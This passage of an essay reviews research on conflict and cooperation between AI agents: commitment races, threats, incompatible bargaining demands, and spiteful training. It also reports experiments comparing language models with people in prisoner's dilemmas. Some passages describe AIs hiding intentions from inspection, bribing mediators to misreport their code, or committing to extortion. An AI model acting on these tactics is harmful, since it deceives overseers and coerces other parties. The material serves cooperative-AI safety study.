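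### The causes of conflict between rational agents

Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* extends Fearon's account to AGIs. It lists the ways agents that maximise their expected utility could end up with an outcome worse for all of them than another available one.

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| An agent cannot or will not reveal private information | A country attacks because it wrongly thinks the other will give up quickly |
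| The agents cannot make binding promises | Two players defect in a prisoner's dilemma |
| They cannot divide the prize or draw lots for it | Two countries claim the same holy site |
| They settle into a pattern that is bad for both | Two hunters each chase hares, though together they could catch a stag |
| They guess wrongly what the other will do | Two drivers head for each other, each expecting the other to swerve |
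| An agent fears that the other will punish cooperation | A program always defects because it expects a punishment for doing anything else |

Clifton considers the bad pattern and the fear of punishment unlikely. Wrong guesses are more serious because they include incompatible commitments, which better information about the other side's strength would not prevent. Spite and a taste for risk can make all these problems worse because they leave fewer agreements that the agent prefers over conflict.

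The argument that the list is complete relies on a result by Kalai and colleagues (2010). If agents have no private information, can make promises that depend on each other's promises, and can draw lots together, they can sustain any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. Agents that fail to reach such an outcome must therefore have had private information, lacked one of the two abilities, or failed to settle on one of these outcomes.

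This list of six causes covers only agents that reason consistently towards fixed goals, so it doesn't fully explain how existing systems fail. A language model, like a person, can also ruin a deal by misreading an offer or miscalculating. The six causes might remain even after developers have fixed these simpler mistakes.

### Proving the truth without giving too much away

The seller in the earlier example would lose no deals if buyers could prove what the good was worth to them. An AI buyer might do this by showing the seller its owner's instructions. A buyer that valued the good at 40 would have a reason to show them if the seller then charged it 39. A buyer that valued it at 100 would rather not, but the seller could infer the higher value from the lack of proof and charge it 99. Both sales would then go through.

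Economists call this process unravelling. It also works with many types of agent, since the strongest have a reason to prove their strength, then the next strongest, and so on until only the weakest remain silent. But it stops if some agents cannot prove their strength, because silence is then no longer a clear sign of weakness.

The owner of an AI buyer might also prefer that its agent could not prove how much it values the good. If most buyers valued the good at 40, the seller would ask everyone for 40, and a buyer that valued it at 100 would gain 60. Once buyers can prove their values, that gain goes to the seller. Companies therefore have a reason to keep their agents' instructions secret, even though openness would lead to more deals overall.

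A party may also be unable to prove how strong it is without revealing technology that the other side could copy or defeat. Clifton suggests that it could reveal the secret only after the other side commits to a particular agreement. For example, if A has the secret, B could commit to accept a lottery that A wins with the same probability as it would win a war, and not to use anything it learns against A. A would then reveal its secret, and they would hold the lottery instead of fighting. Clifton reports that DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) showed that an efficient equilibrium always exists for agents that can disclose and commit in this way.

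Both sides should bind themselves to the lottery before they hear the odds. Suppose B is sure it would win, but a neutral expert who has seen both sides' secrets says the chances are even. B then knows that A has a hidden advantage and can look for it. If B has already bound itself to the lottery, it gains nothing by looking.

AIs might be able to share private information more safely than people can when negotiating a deal. They could make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect each other in isolation, release only the terms of the deal, and then delete the copies. Companies use auditors and confidentiality agreements for similar purposes, but an auditor still remembers what was in the files. The AIs' method still relies on a binding commitment. If one AI reveals a secret and the other can then go back on its word, the first is worse off than if it had kept quiet.

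### Programs that read each other

Software offers one way to make a promise binding. In the simplest model, two people each submit a program to play the prisoner's dilemma for them. Each program reads the other's code and then chooses whether to cooperate. If neither person could do better by submitting a different program, the two programs form a program equilibrium.

The oldest solution is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier, two people who submit this program get 3 each. If one of them submits anything else, the other's program defects and the one who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. But as Conitzer and Oesterheld point out, this is fragile because the two programs have to match exactly. Agents from different companies would not match, and even two versions of the same agent might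 differ by a line.

A more robust program checks what the other program would do. It works in two steps:

1. With a probability of 1%, cooperate immediately.
2. Otherwise, simulate the other program playing against this one, and do whatever it does.

When the program meets a copy of itself, each simulation may start another simulation inside it. The program has a 1% chance of cooperating immediately at each level, so the chain ends after about 100 levels on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each program above it copies that move. The program cooperates only 1% of the time against an opponent that always defects. Submitting such a defector would earn an average of 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04 points, compared with 3 for cooperating.

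Other researchers have designed programs that cooperate if they can prove mathematically that the other program will cooperate. These programs can also cooperate with programs whose code differs from their own.

This approach is considerably harder to apply to a large neural network than to these small programs. Simulating a language model means running the whole model, possibly at many levels, and it is still hard to verify which code the other side is running. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that their theoretical model relies on the people who submit the programs to choose well, and leaves open how an AI should learn to cooperate in this way by itself. Even if a language model can read its partner's code, it may not make good use of it.

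### Ways to make a promise believable

Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* surveys the mechanisms that advanced AIs could use to make promises to each other and finds potentially serious faults in all of them.

| Mechanism | How it would work | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent design | Others inspect the agent's code or goals | Large networks are hard to read, and the agent may have prepared a trick elsewhere |
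| Central arbitrator | A far more powerful system checks whether each agent means what it promises | It may cost more than the deals are worth |
| Network of trust | A trusts B and B trusts C, so B can vouch for C to A | It depends on which agents happen to trust each other |
| Automatic device | A simple machine carries out the promise | It cannot handle complicated contracts and may go off by mistake |
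| Delegation | The agent appoints a negotiator with different goals | Others still have to check the negotiator |
| Reputation and punishment | An agent that breaks a promise loses later deals or pays a penalty | The agent may be honest only until the stakes are high enough |

Leskelä supports the doubts about transparency and arbitrators with the example of *C. elegans*, a worm with only 302 neurons, whose behaviour scientists still mostly cannot predict from a map of its connections. The comparison may be too pessimistic. In a reply to *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a forum version of the same essay, one commenter noted that researchers have the worm's wiring but probably not the strength of each connection. An AI inspecting another network would have both. The commenter thought inspecting a network might be easier than hiding intentions in one. To guard against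 later changes, an agent could publicly bind itself to use the network the other side had checked.

Delegation is already common in human business. A manager whose job is to keep a company in a market, whatever the effect on profits, will resist a new competitor more stubbornly than the owners would. Competitors who know this may stay away. An AI could deploy a negotiator with suitably different goals, but the others would have to believe that the negotiator had those goals, which is the original problem.

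Reputation is also less reliable than it looks, because an agent planning for the very long term could keep its word in a hundred small deals and break it in the one that matters. A commenter on the forum version replied that early partners could split important matters into many small decisions, so that no single betrayal is worth much. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a related approach, in which two sides take turns giving up options, each checking the other's last step before taking its own. They also mention a model of cooperation on social networks in which a gradual change in conditions suddenly moves the players from complete cooperation to none. A system of reputations could therefore seem to work well until shortly before it failed.

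More encouragingly, Leskelä concludes that if others can verify a commitment only through a long inspection, they will agree to the inspection for a trade that benefits them but not for a threat against them. AIs might then find it easier to commit to cooperation than to extortion. Automatic devices are an exception, since they suit threats better than they suit complicated contracts.

Blockchains already provide some devices of this kind. They are shared records that no single party can easily alter, and people use them to run contracts as programs. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) treats them as a test of what happens to automatic commitments when real money is at stake. Most of the researchers work for blockchain organisations, so they have an interest in promoting the technology, but many of their examples show it failing.

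On these systems, the party that makes promises credible can also cheat, because whoever decides the order of transactions can see a pending trade and insert another just before it to profit at the trader's expense. Sun and colleagues also warn that agents could bribe a mediator to misreport what code the agents are running. A single operator can pose as many separate agents, which makes identity checks and reputations less useful than they are among people.

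Cryptography can reduce the need for a trusted mediator by letting a company prove that a particular network produced a given output without revealing the network. In 2023, Sun and colleagues reported that the available methods could handle networks about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and made them 10 to 20 times slower. Most real systems relied on watching for cheating and punishing it afterwards. People enforce most agreements this way too, and it fails when the gain from a single act of cheating exceeds the penalty.

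### Why capable AIs may still fail

Clifton accepts that AGIs may be much better than people at revealing information and making binding promises, but gives three reasons why this might not be enough. One is strategic pressure while AIs are developing rapidly. An AI that knew how to redesign itself to be transparent and trustworthy might still decide not to, because the work could take time and resources that its rivals would spend on getting ahead. Countries and companies face the same choice, so this pressure alone would leave AIs cooperating about as well as people do. They would do worse if falling behind for a few months harmed an AI more than it harms a country.

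AIs may also become able to do great damage before they learn to inspect each other or build trustworthy successors. Clifton expects that early AGIs in this position might not be much better than people at solving problems of information and commitment. This seems the most relevant of the three reasons for AIs built from neural networks, since an AI can carry out an attack without understanding its own goals, let alone proving them to others. Clifton also notes that somewhat more credible commitments could encourage agents to make more threats, which would increase the losses from conflict until agents became much better at committing.

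The last reason is that some facts may take too many resources to prove. A very complex AI civilisation's willingness to fight might depend on so many things that others could discover it only by running huge simulations. Greater intelligence would not necessarily help, because the AI being checked would also be more complex. People cannot verify each other's intentions directly either, so this limit gives no reason to think AIs would cooperate less well than people do.

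The main argument that AIs would do worse is that people can convince each other of their honesty without formal proof. Following Ngo, Leskelä argues that people have adapted so strongly to social life that they could be much better at being honest and believable than AIs trained separately by very different methods. Leskelä expects that such AIs could be poor at making commitments at first, even if they surpassed people in most other ways, and improve once they had redesigned themselves to be more transparent.

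## Deals lost to incompatible demands

Two AIs that can prove everything they know and keep every promise they make can still commit to incompatible demands. Suppose A and B have 100 to divide. Each must commit to demanding 60 or 40 before learning the other's demand, and neither can back down afterwards. If both demand 60, the total exceeds 100 and both get nothing.

| | B demands 40 | B demands 60 |
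|---|---|---|
| A demands 40 | 40, 40 | 40, 60 |
| A demands 60 | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

If A demands 40, it is certain to get 40. If A thinks that B will demand 40 with probability *p*, demanding 60 gets A 60*p* on average, which is more than 40 when *p* is above two-thirds. If each agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the other will demand 40, each expects to get 42 on average by demanding 60, so both demand 60 and get nothing.

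Better predictions would not fully prevent incompatible demands. If two agents dividing 100 each demand 60 a third of the time and 40 otherwise, both can predict the other's odds correctly and neither can gain by changing its behaviour. They still both demand 60 one time in nine, and then get nothing. Each gets 40 on average, but would average 50 if they tossed a coin for the larger share.

Neither agent has hidden anything or broken a promise. Clifton points out that credibility and openness do not solve the problem, because agents will sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to. Stronger commitment can make things worse, since two agents that could back down from incompatible demands would still have 100 to divide.

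### Crawford's model of impasse

The economist Thomas Schelling saw bargaining as a struggle in which each side tries to convince the other that it cannot retreat. In 1982, Crawford turned this idea into a formal model. Both sides announce a demand at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each side privately learns the penalty it would face for backing down, then either sticks to its demand or accepts what the other has offered. The penalty is either zero or greater than the value of the whole prize. For example, a union leader who settles for less than the announced demand might lose the job, or might find that the members don't mind.

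*Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) analyses a slightly simplified version, in which two sides that both back down each get what the other offered and split the rest equally. Suppose each side has a 20% chance of being unable to back down, and both plan to demand 50 out of 100. A can do better by demanding 66. B will back down if it can, because it would get nothing by holding out if A can't back down. If both can back down, A gets 58, which is the 50 that B offered plus half of the 16 that neither offered. If only B can back down, A gets 66, and if only A can, A still gets the 50 that B offered. A gets nothing only if neither can back down, which happens 4% of the time. On average, A gets about 56. B can reason the same way, so the even split is not stable.

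Dutta proves that if each side's chance of being stuck is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement. Whatever that chance is, there is also an equilibrium in which the deal fails whenever both sides are stuck. In that equilibrium, 4% of deals fail if each side is stuck 20% of the time, and 81% fail if each is stuck 90% of the time. *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008) reaches a stronger conclusion by assuming that an attempt to commit has a small cost and a fixed chance of success. In its model, once both sides discard strategies that are always worse than another, the only remaining outcome is that the deal fails whenever both attempts succeed.

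Stronger commitment does not always have this effect. The results above assume that backing down carries either no penalty or a ruinous one, or that whether a side can back down is a matter of luck. When Dutta allowed penalties in between, and let each side learn both penalties almost exactly before deciding whether to give way, disagreement disappeared in many cases, including every case where both sides faced the same penalty. A greedy demand leaves the other side little to accept and so makes it less willing to give way, which gives each side a reason to ask for less.

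High penalties for conceding can bring two sides closer together. In a simple case in Dutta (2012), *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, each side incurs a known penalty for every unit it concedes. If the penalty is 1 per unit for both, one side's share in a stable agreement can be anything from about 33% to 67%. If it is 9 per unit, the range narrows to between about 47% and 53%. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) extends the result to bargaining over many rounds. As the penalty rises, the possible agreements narrow to a single division, provided that the two sides never follow a plan that both would rather renegotiate.

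In these more hopeful models, each side decides whether to give way knowing how hard it would be for the other to back down. Two AIs that rewrite their own code before they meet do not know this about each other.

### Racing to commit

An agent could avoid a collision by learning the other's demand before making its own. But if the other has already committed itself to demanding 60, the best it can do is take 40. Each would therefore prefer to commit first and let the other find out. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that this could push AIs into making commitments too early, with disastrous results.

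One argument concerns agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if resisting would be worse for it, even if the other side created the threat on purpose. It also makes threats when it expects others to give in. In the game of chicken, two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel will beat such an agent, unless the agent has already thrown out its own.

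Whether an agent counts as committing first depends on how much it knows about the other when it commits, rather than on clock time. If it studies the other before committing, it may discover a commitment that it then has to work around. This can happen even before the two meet, if one can predict the other by simulating it. An AI may therefore want to commit while it still knows little, even though it would choose more wisely if it waited.

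Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that think for a while and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies severely, but have slightly different ideas of bullying. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which chooses the agreement with the largest product of the two sides' gains. The other objects to demands above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which makes each side's gain proportional to the most it could have gained.

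These rules often agree, but not always. Suppose A and B have 100 units of land to divide, they get nothing without an agreement, and B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives each 50, because that maximizes the product of their gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, because the most A could gain is 100, twice the most B could gain. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, together they demand about 117 units. Each thinks the other is trying to exploit it, and they go to war.

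Kokotajlo argues that greater intelligence may not prevent this, because an AI is under pressure to commit before it has finished thinking. At that point it might not be wiser than people in the ways that matter, and even if it were, it could make mistakes that people have not anticipated. The AIs would do better as a group if they all waited and learned more, but each does better by going first. Kokotajlo says he is not certain that the problem is big, and he does not predict disaster by default.

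The argument relies heavily on agents giving in to demands. If an agent is known to reject unfair demands even when accepting would leave it better off, others gain nothing by racing to make them. People who turn down low offers in the ultimatum game behave this way. But the two AGIs in Kokotajlo's example were also trying to resist bullies, and their resistance caused the war because they disagreed about what was unfair.

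### Proposed ways out of the race

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from 12 April 2025, argues that the time pressure is mostly imaginary. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.) According to the post, an AI only has to commit before it looks at the other side's commitment. It can put off looking for as long as it likes while it thinks carefully and chooses a demand that is likely to be compatible with what other careful agents choose.

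The post also suggests limiting the damage from small mistakes. Suppose A and B each demand 51% of a pie. Each destroys anything the other takes above 49%, plus another half a percentage point for every point its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, not much less than the 50% they could have had. Without the extra punishment, an agent could demand 70% in the hope that the other would give in, and lose nothing if it didn't.

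This works well only if the guesses are close. If both sides demanded 60% under the same rule, each would get only 20%. According to the post, superintelligent agents would guess well.

Its author soon became less sure, and on 13 April put the chance that the solution works at 75%, because an AI might accidentally imagine the other side accurately while deciding what to demand. On 16 April, the author described a possibly fatal flaw. An agent might do better by adding an exception to its commitment, to give in to anyone who became immovable without knowing about the exception. This would avoid some fights without encouraging anyone to become immovable, since the exception covers only those who did not know about it. But if agents adopt it, those who blindly make themselves immovable win again. The author still thought that graded punishment could stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster,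 which is a much weaker claim than the title's.

A commenter had offered a different reason for optimism. Refusing an unfair demand punishes an agent for having made itself immovable, so if agents can predict refusal, fewer will do so. The author came to think this might be the better explanation, but was less confident that races would end fairly. The commenter's argument works only if agents can predict each other well enough for an expected refusal to influence the earlier choice to become immovable.

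Another proposal is to delay commitments. Agents would register them on a shared system, such as a blockchain, where each commitment stays tentative for a fixed time. Suppose A registers a demand of 60, and B then registers the same demand before seeing A's. Before the time runs out, each sends a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its demand. Only B, which registered second, may make its decision depend on A's. B can therefore choose to withdraw if A does not, and settle for 40 instead of nothing. The agents would still race to register first, but the loser would get 20 less than the winner instead of losing the whole deal.

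The difficulty is getting everyone to use the system. An agent could make a binding commitment somewhere else, or hire an intermediary to publish its decision early. B might also refuse to withdraw to gain a reputation for ruthlessness. The proposal would help most where a court or a large market already decides which commitments count.

Some researchers want to work on this problem now rather than leave it to future AIs, even though those AIs will presumably be better at game theory than people are. They argue that skill at other tasks might not carry over to commitment races, and that the first AGIs may have thought about these races less than human specialists have. People could also build bad commitments into early AGIs before the AGIs can consider them. Even an AI that does what its owners want might follow a theory of rational choice that they would find reckless, and AIs may not all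 arrive at the same theory. A modest precaution would be to tell AIs to consult people before making such commitments. This would slow an AI down, so it would be least attractive to a developer that feared losing a race.

### Disagreement about fairness

Agents can make incompatible demands without racing or even being selfish. Suppose two people, A and B, each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If they both choose Bach, A gets 4 and B gets 1. If they both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing. An impartial person could defend any of three choices. Bach gives the larger total, 5 compared with 4. Stravinsky is better for whoever is worse off. Tossing a coin to decide which concert they both attend gives the largest product of average payoffs, 3 × 1.5.

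In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when agents learn different answers. They trained small programs that learned to play four games by trial and error, before language models became common as agents.

| Game | How it works |
|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | The players have one obvious way to cooperate |
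| Coin Game | A player gets 1 for any coin it picks up, but loses 2 if the other takes a coin of its colour |
| Repeated Bach or Stravinsky | The players can cooperate in two ways, each of which favours a different idea of fairness |
| Bargaining version of the Coin Game | The players pick up some coins together, which benefits one of them more, and other coins alone |

The programs learned by one of two methods. In the first, each program accounts for how its own changes will affect what the other learns next. In the second, the programmer chooses a welfare function, a formula that scores how good an outcome is for both players together. The program learns to maximise that score with a cooperative partner and to punish a partner that departs from the plan. One formula added up the players' payoffs, and another also subtracted a penalty for inequality.

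Stastny and colleagues then compared programs that had trained together (self-play) with programs that had trained separately (cross-play). In the prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, separately trained programs usually still cooperated. In the two bargaining games, they did slightly worse than in self-play if they had the same idea of fairness, and much worse if they had different ones. In the bargaining version of the Coin Game, the programs that punished cheating sometimes mistook a different idea of fairness for cheating and retaliated.

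In Bach or Stravinsky, the programs without a welfare function settled on different concerts in different training runs. Two companies could therefore end up with incompatible agents even if they used the same method and neither made a deliberate choice about fairness.

To reduce these failures, Stastny and colleagues built "norm-adaptive" agents, which can follow more than one rule of fairness. An agent starts with one rule from a list. If its partner seems to follow a different rule on the list, the agent picks again from the list at random. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the rules. Two such agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no rule in common.

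However, a flexible agent can be exploited. Suppose A will accept either concert, while B accepts only Stravinsky. They always end up at Stravinsky, so A gets 2 and never 4. If B were flexible, A would do better by accepting only Bach. But if each accepts only its preferred concert, they get nothing, just like the two agents that demanded 60. Stastny and colleagues prove more generally that an agent that can reach a good agreement with partners who follow different rules gives those partners a reason to take advantage of it.

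The experiments did not include a human baseline, and the programs were far simpler than a language model. The programs also had access to each other's payoffs, which makes agreement easier than between companies that keep their interests secret. Stastny and colleagues suggested that future agents could discuss which principles to follow. Language models can now do this, but a model that works for one company still has a reason to argue for the principle that favours that company.

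### Agents that would rather fight

Clifton also considers agents whose preferences make them less averse to conflict. A spiteful agent gains when another loses. An unforgiving agent would rather punish the other side indefinitely than accept anything but its preferred settlement. Two unforgiving agents that prefer different settlements would behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, though neither had chosen to commit.

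A milder form of spite also makes agreement harder. In the earlier dispute over a prize worth 20, each side loses 1 by going to war. If A and B are equally strong, both prefer any split that gives A between 9 and 11 to war. But if each also values every unit the other loses at half a unit of its own, neither will accept less than about 9.7, so the range for A shrinks to between about 9.7 and 10.3. If each values the other's loss as much as its own gain, an even split is only as good as war for both, and any other split is worse than war for one of them. A small misjudgement of the other's strength would then be enough to start a war.

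Training could produce spiteful agents if it rewards them for doing better than their opponents instead of for doing well. An agent that gives up 1 point to make its opponent lose 3 lowers its own score but rises in the ranking. If developers keep the agents that rank highest, they select for spite. Clifton compares this with theories of how spite and hostility to outsiders evolved in living things. Spite could also come from human data, if an AI copies the biases that lead people into fights they later regret.

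Clifton considers the extreme cases unlikely. People can be spiteful too, so the case for expecting AIs to do worse depends on how developers train them. Developers could reward agents for their own results instead of their rank, but a company that sells trading agents may not want to if its customers care about beating competitors.

### Making failure less costly

If AIs cannot always avoid making incompatible demands, they might at least make the result less harmful. Reducing the harm isn't enough, though, because it would probably make incompatible demands more common. Suppose that A and B get 20 each, instead of nothing, if they both demand 60. Demanding 60 is then the better choice whenever the other is more than 50% likely to demand 40, where before it had to be more than two-thirds likely.

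A safe Pareto improvement is meant to avoid this. It changes how agents bargain without leaving any party worse off, whatever the original bargaining would have produced. One version gives an AI a surrogate goal of preventing something harmless, as if it mattered. Suppose A threatens to destroy a factory worth 30 unless B pays 10. B's owner could design B to treat a threat to simulate clouds on a computer exactly like a threat to destroy the factory. A can then threaten to simulate clouds instead. If B would have paid to save the factory, it pays A the same 10 not to simulate clouds. If B would have refused, A simulates some clouds and the factory survives.

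A will switch to the harmless threat only if it is sure that B is just as likely to pay. B therefore has to show A how it makes decisions, and A has to believe that this will not change once the factory is safe. Carrying out the harmless threat must also be no worse for A than carrying out the real one. B's owner needs to know that A will not use both threats, or make more threats because the harmless kind brings less blame. According to Clifton, the published version of the idea relies on AIs being very good at making commitments and disclosing information. Early AGIs may lack these abilities, so they might be unable to use the method when they most need it. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies conflict between AIs, published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements in April 2026.

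### Settling the rules beforehand

Torges argues that developers should agree on the rules before their AIs interact. Agents that train together learn to avoid failed deals because these lower their rewards, but agents that train separately have no such pressure to become compatible. They can also differ in what they assume about others, so one might mistake another's serious threat for a bluff.

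If the AIs try to settle on a common rule after they meet, they will have to bargain over it, because any rule will favour one of them over another. They will also have to bargain over any second rule they need to settle that dispute. Clifton suggests that agents could commit in advance to try another way of bargaining whenever their first demands are incompatible, and another if that fails. This would help if the agents cared less about the later procedures than about the prize itself. Torges adds that many AIs may be reasonable enough to talk it through, but finds no guarantee that training will make them so.

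Torges argues that developers are in a better position because they cannot easily predict which rule will favour their own system, but can see that all of them would lose from a catastrophic conflict. Their problem is therefore more like that of the two friends who only need to name a station. Torges also cites Young, who argued in 1989 that negotiators who don't know exactly what they could win have more reason to explore possible deals and less reason to hold firm. Young accepted that such negotiators may miss some gains.

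Developers could give their systems compatible rules for bargaining, or they could build one system together. A joint system would remove the bargaining between AIs, but developers would have to share control and keep two teams working together. Torges expects that most would find it easier to make their systems compatible, and knows of no case in which competitors merged just to solve a coordination problem. Competitors with such problems usually agree on technical standards instead.

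None of this is certain to happen without encouragement. If one developer is clearly ahead, the others can adapt to its rules. In a close race, each may fix its own rules before it sees anyone else's. Torges suggests holding tournaments between different companies' systems and testing each new system against existing ones in a closed environment. The tests could backfire by giving developers a reason to release first, so that others have to adapt to them. Competition law may also limit how closely companies can cooperate.

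Developers may know more about their interests than Torges supposes. A company that sells agents to large retailers could probably guess whether it would gain from a rule that splits profits evenly. Torges's argument is strongest for general rules made early, before companies know which side of a deal their agents will usually be on.

### Would people do better?

Kokotajlo considers the objection that threats and damaging fights might be rare among AGIs because they are fairly rare among people. He replies that people find it hard to bind themselves, whereas an AGI might make a lifelong commitment by editing its own code. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but the threat was harmless because she could not have carried it out for long. In *The Princess Bride*, Inigo Montoya does devote his life to revenge, but only because someone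 murdered his father.

Bargaining theory gives this some support. In one equilibrium, deals fail whenever both sides are stuck. Two people who each have a 10% chance of being stuck then lose 1% of their deals, while two AIs that are nearly always stuck lose nearly all of theirs. Tatur, in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, proves that as both sides' power to commit shrinks towards zero, all the model's equilibria approach one agreement, a version of the Nash bargaining solution. But Dutta's work on gradual costs shows that strong commitments can also lead to agreement, so the outcome depends on what kind of commitments AIs would make.

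People also tend to commit slowly and in public, which gives the other side time to see how firm a commitment is. Dutta describes a dispute between the Indian government and the campaigner Anna Hazare over an anti-corruption bill. Neither knew which side the public would take when they made their demands. Rallies and opinion polls then showed that Hazare had enormous support and would lose credibility by retreating, while the government had less to lose. The government backed down. Two AIs that committed themselves within a second of each other would not have this time to learn, unless their developers built in a delay.

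Human commitments can also be strong. According to Torges, the governments of the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war in 1962, although both would have regarded it as a moral catastrophe. And a company can create a rigid negotiator without an AGI, by instructing an existing agent or a salesperson never to accept less than 60. The salesperson may be more likely to phone the office before losing a valuable deal, but a developer could give an agent the same option.

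Shared conventions are the other possible advantage. Torges notes that people have a common evolutionary history and an increasingly common culture, while AIs might have neither. But conventions differ a good deal even among people. Henrich and colleagues (2005), whom Torges cites, found that average offers in the ultimatum game ranged from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies, compared with 42% to 48% among Western university students. Someone who expects 50% may well reject an offer from a person who considers 25% normal.

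Most studies have found that people cooperate less in games with people from other cultures than with people from their own. Torges treats this as weak evidence that different conventions cause the failures to cooperate, because people may trust strangers less. The finding still suggests that any advantage humans have over AI systems in cooperating exists mainly among people who share a culture.

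Kokotajlo, Clifton and Torges give reasons to suppose that pairs of people would bargain better than pairs of AIs, but they do not compare the two on the same problem, so they have not shown it. Their reasons apply best to AIs that can permanently rewrite themselves or that learned to bargain in isolation. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about splitting things evenly, so two of them might settle on 50–50 more readily than two strangers from different societies would. They might still disagree in a case like the Bach and Stravinsky concerts, where an even split reduces the total and people have no single convention for the models to copy.

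## Language models and people in the same social dilemmas

We cannot determine from theory whether two language models would cooperate more readily than two strangers, but researchers can put both pairs in the same game and compare them. They have mostly used the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, which people have played in experiments for decades. Experiments that pair a person with a model provide only indirect evidence. So far, some models have cooperated far more than people and others far less, sometimes within a single experiment.

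### Models that almost always cooperate

Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, had five small AI models play 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against another AI agent. They compared the results with an earlier experiment in which people played each other. Two cooperators got 3 points each, and two defectors got 1 each. If only one player defected, the defector got 4 and the cooperator got 0.

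People cooperated 56.1% of the time when they kept the same partner, but 28.5% of the time when their partners changed between rounds. The models Falcon, Gemma and Qwen cooperated more than 87% of the time in both versions, and Llama also cooperated more than people in both. Phi, the exception, cooperated 28% of the time with a fixed partner, half as often as people did, and 50% of the time when it was told that its partners would change.

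The table shows people's average points over the 100 rounds and the points that one agent running each model earned.

| Player | Same partner | Changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 212 | 157 |
| Qwen | 300 | 300 |
| Falcon | 293 | 285 |
| Gemma | 289 | 270 |
| Llama | 240 | 233 |
| Phi | 177 | 248 |

Two players who always cooperate get 300 points each, and two who always defect get 100. Four of the five models therefore did better than people when partners stayed the same, and all five did better when partners changed.

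The comparison with changing partners is not fair, though, because people actually met different partners, while each model only read that its partner would change and then played an agent with no memory of earlier rounds. The fixed-partner version is much closer to what people did, but it comes from a small study by two authors at a high school, with one run of each model and no statistical tests.

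A further problem is that the models had to answer with a single letter, and B (for blue) always meant cooperate. Qwen answered B in every round of both versions, so we can't tell whether it was inclined to cooperate or just preferred that letter. Swapping the meanings of the colours in half of the runs would have shown which.

Other researchers have found that language models cooperate more than people. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, cite four such studies of various social dilemmas, but mostly don't say whether the models played each other, people or fixed programs. They give more detail about an experiment in which two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. The copies cooperated at high rates, mostly by always cooperating or by playing tit for tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the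 other player's last move.

The GPT-3.5 agents cooperated about as much when another round was unlikely or the benefit of cooperating was small, whereas people cooperate less in those cases. Two copies that cooperate regardless of these conditions will both do well together, often better than two cautious people, but a partner that defects could exploit either of them.

### People playing GPT-5.2

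Anwar and Georgalos also ran their own experiment, in which 234 people at two British universities played either each other or GPT-5.2, a more recent OpenAI model. No AI played another AI. Each person played seven matches, and after every round there was an 80% chance of another round. If both players cooperated, each got 30 points, and if both defected, each got 17. If only one defected, the defector got 37 points and the cooperator got none. Participants received 8 pence for each point they earned in one randomly chosen match.

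| Partner | Chat | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before each match | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before each round | 83% |
| Another person | Before each round | 69% |

With the same opportunities to chat, pairs of a person and GPT-5.2 cooperated 14 percentage points more than pairs of people. Much of this difference came from the AI's choices, since the people themselves cooperated only about 8 points more often with GPT-5.2 than with another person. That 8-point difference was of borderline statistical significance and was no longer distinguishable from zero in the last three matches.

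GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least 89% of matches, whether or not it could chat. When cooperation broke down, the person had defected first in 99.6% of cases without chat, 82% with chat before the match and 95% with chat before every round.

After a defection, however, GPT-5.2 was less forgiving than people. Without chat, it almost always punished a defection. The punishment lasted 2.4 rounds on average, and in about 60% of cases it continued until the match ended. People often did not punish at all, and they carried out only about half of the threats they had made in the chat. GPT-5.2 mostly played tit for tat, and many people who could not chat kept defecting, so some of its long punishments may reflect its partners' behaviour.

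This suggests that two copies of GPT-5.2 would probably start by cooperating and then copy each other's moves, so they would seldom have a reason to defect and might well cooperate more than pairs of people do. But if one defected by mistake, the two could go on punishing each other for a long time. Both predictions are guesses that only an experiment with two copies could confirm.

The comparison between human and AI partners also has weaknesses. People had 120 seconds to chat with GPT-5.2 before each round but only 40 seconds to chat with another person, and their messages to each other were typically two words long. The pairs of people also played at a different university from the people who chatted with the AI. Part of the 14-point difference may come from the longer conversations or the different participants.

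It is also unclear why people cooperated with the AI. Anwar and Georgalos estimate that about 40% of people played tit for tat with another person, while a similar share always cooperated with GPT-5.2. But these strategies produce the same choices until someone defects, and when people could chat with the AI, fewer than one round in six came after a defection. In an earlier version of the paper, Anwar and Georgalos concluded that people cooperated with the AI by following conditional rules, without the trust found between people.

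### Reasoning and free-riding

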